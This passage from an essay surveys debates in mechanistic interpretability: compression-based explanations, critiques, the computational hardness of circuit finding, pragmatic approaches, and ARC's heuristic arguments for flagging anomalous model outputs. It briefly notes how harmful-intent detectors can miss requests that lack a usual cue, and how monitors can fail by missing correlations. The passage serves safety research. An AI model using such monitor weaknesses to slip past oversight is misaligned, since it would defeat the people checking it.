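A more serious problem is that the shortest description of a network's behaviour can be wrong about how the network produces it. Since every step in this classifier is linear, we can merge the shared step with the animal part. That leaves two boxes with 64 weights each, and the new description takes only 1,136 bits. It gives the same answers but omits the four numbers that the network computes in the shared step. Gauderis and colleagues' strict definition excludes the merger, because every original component must have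 a counterpart in the new description. A looser version that they allow in practice permits it, because that version compares only the overall behaviour.

They link compression to human understanding through the choice of code. If structures that people find easy to understand, such as sparse ones, get short codes, then shortening the description should also make it easier to understand. Their formal results don't assume that networks have such structure. If a network lacks it, no description of the right kind will be much shorter than the original. In practice, failing to find a much shorter description wouldn't prove that none exists.

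### What people can understand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a strong and a weak version of their conjecture of explanatory optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak version replaces "everything" with "most". The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which affect a network's behaviour but which people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation. They argue that if most of a model's concepts were alien, it is unclear how interpretability research could proceed. On this view, at least the weak version has to be true for the field to succeed. They leave precise definitions of terms such as "most" to others.

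Their argument is convincing for research that aims at human understanding, but it doesn't show that the explanation has to be simple. The strong version allows people as much time as they need, memory aids and other tools, so a very long explanation could satisfy it. A short algorithm could violate it if one of its few variables were a concept alien to humans.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the sceptical case in their AI Frontiers commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph that explained the whole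 model would have to compress it about a billion times. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression into simple rules discards unusual cases, where dangerous behaviour often arises. They also consider the field's record poor. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits.

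*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist, because mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing, for example, can be one step in a larger mechanism, and the opening and closing of channels in its membrane explains how it fires. Neither level is more real than the other. By this standard, a meteorologist's account of how a storm forms can be mechanistic too. This answers the charge well, but a high-level account must still be short enough to grasp and detailed enough to cover unusual cases.

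The argument from file size has limited force because it concerns a single explanation of everything a model does, whereas researchers usually try to explain one behaviour at a time. Much of a large model may also consist of stored facts. For example, "find the state, then look up its capital" describes the same mechanism whether the lookup table has 50 entries or 50,000, although a full account would have to include the table.

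A short explanation also does not imply that training could have found a small network. Simple formulas could replace most of the modular-addition transformer's MLP neurons. This result shows that large networks can contain simple mechanisms, but because the task has a short solution, it does not show that they usually do.

Simon and colleagues respond to more general doubts about whether deep learning can have a scientific theory. They agree that the main difficulty is complexity, since everything in a network can be measured. They compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world, and aim instead for theories of particular aspects of training. Some of these theories are already useful. For example, laws that predict how performance improves with size help engineers decide how to allocate computing power. But Simon and colleagues expect that extending this work to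 large language models will take considerable time.

The point about unusual cases is stronger, and the evidence from circuits supports it. In the model with standard training, the indirect-object circuit needed sixteen times as many connections to reach 95% faithfulness as to reach 85%. The remaining behaviour may therefore need a much longer explanation than the typical behaviour did. If the dangerous cases are in the remaining behaviour, a short explanation of the typical behaviour will be of limited help.

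But representation engineering relies on simple structure too. Its usual methods search for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, so they work best when the concept has a linear encoding. A single direction is also a heavily compressed summary that can miss exceptions, just as a short algorithm can.

### What it costs to find an explanation

Finding an explanation that people could understand may also take too long. A network with 300 units has more possible subsets of units than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check them all. A clever method might not need to, but Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in a 2025 paper that for many kinds of circuit, probably no method is fast on every network. They studied tasks such as finding the smallest set of units in a multi-layer feedforward network that still produces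 a given output. Many of these problems remain hard even if an approximate answer will do.

The word "probably" reflects the kind of proof involved. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions we can check quickly. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) explains why a fast method for an NP-hard problem is unlikely to exist, though nobody has proved that none does.

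That paper is about a different problem, finding variables that predict an outcome in the same way across several environments. It shows that the problem remains NP-hard even if the data determine a unique answer. Identifiability therefore doesn't guarantee an efficient search, and even if we knew that only one explanation of a network was correct, finding it could still take too long.

These results are about the worst case. They imply that no method is fast on every network unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved quickly. Researchers often prove such results by constructing special networks that encode puzzles already known to be hard, so the networks engineers train aren't necessarily among the hard cases. Airline scheduling problems are of a kind that is NP-hard in general, but airlines solve large ones because the schedules they need have helpful structure.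 Simple structure might also help in finding circuits, as the Fourier transform did for modular addition. But when the search has no guarantee, we can't tell how far its result is from the smallest circuit. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that current algorithms typically find circuits that are only approximately optimal.

Adolfi and co-workers also identify easier problems, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one unit whose removal would break it. Suppose we number 1,000 units and remove them in order. The complete network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more unit must break it. We can find such a point in about ten tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit may be far larger than necessary. In this case, the search is hard mostly because the circuit must be the smallest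 one, so requiring less simplicity makes the search practical.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene. By this standard, simplicity is often convenient rather than necessary. A complicated explanation may be better for someone who needs accurate predictions, while a rough one may be enough for someone who only wants to steer a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what people already know and what they want to do with it.

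Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a practical approach of this kind in 2025. In March, it announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. AI Frontiers notes that the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In December, Neel Nanda and his co-workers on the team published a pragmatic vision for the field. They moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and proposed starting from problems that matter for safety. For each problem, researchers choose a task on which they can measure progress and try simple methods before complicated ones. Simon and colleagues describe the field as split into an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic one, which is mostly interested in targeted interventions.

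The pragmatic approach makes it easier to notice that a method isn't working. It doesn't require the model's mechanism to be simple, though its tools may depend on simple structure. For example, a probe that reads a single direction needs a linear encoding. Good results on the chosen task can mislead. A detector might respond to a cue that usually accompanies harmful requests, and then miss a harmful request that lacks it. Knowing the mechanism would help researchers anticipate this, which is a reason to do some ambitious work even when a simpler method performs well.

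The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, has proposed explanations that no person needs to understand. In 2022, Paul Christiano and his colleagues there introduced heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving a bound on it. By default, a heuristic argument treats the parts of a calculation as independent, and the estimate changes when someone points out a connection between them.

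Suppose two units are each active on 10% of inputs. With no further information, we estimate that both are active on 1%. If we then notice that they detect the same feature, we raise the estimate to 10%. A proof based only on the two 10% figures would have to allow for anything from 0% to 10%. In a large network, a program might find and apply millions of such corrections, and the final estimate could be useful even if nobody read the corrections.

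ARC hopes to use these arguments to detect unusual behaviour. A program would first explain why a model behaves as it does during training, and then check whether the same explanation accounts for a new output. If it doesn't, the program would flag the output. No person would have to understand the explanation, so it could involve concepts alien to people.

Even these explanations have to compress something, or a list of the network's output for every input would count as a complete explanation. ARC has suggested adding the information in an explanation to the surprise that remains once we have it, with a smaller total meaning a better explanation. Millions of minor correlations could make the total small, so the network would need some regularity, but not a short algorithm, a linear encoding or known algebra.

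The main risk is that the program will miss a connection. In the example with two units, overlooking their shared feature makes the estimate ten times too low. If a disaster requires several safeguards to fail together, and one flaw can disable them all, treating the safeguards as independent could make the disaster look much less likely than it is.
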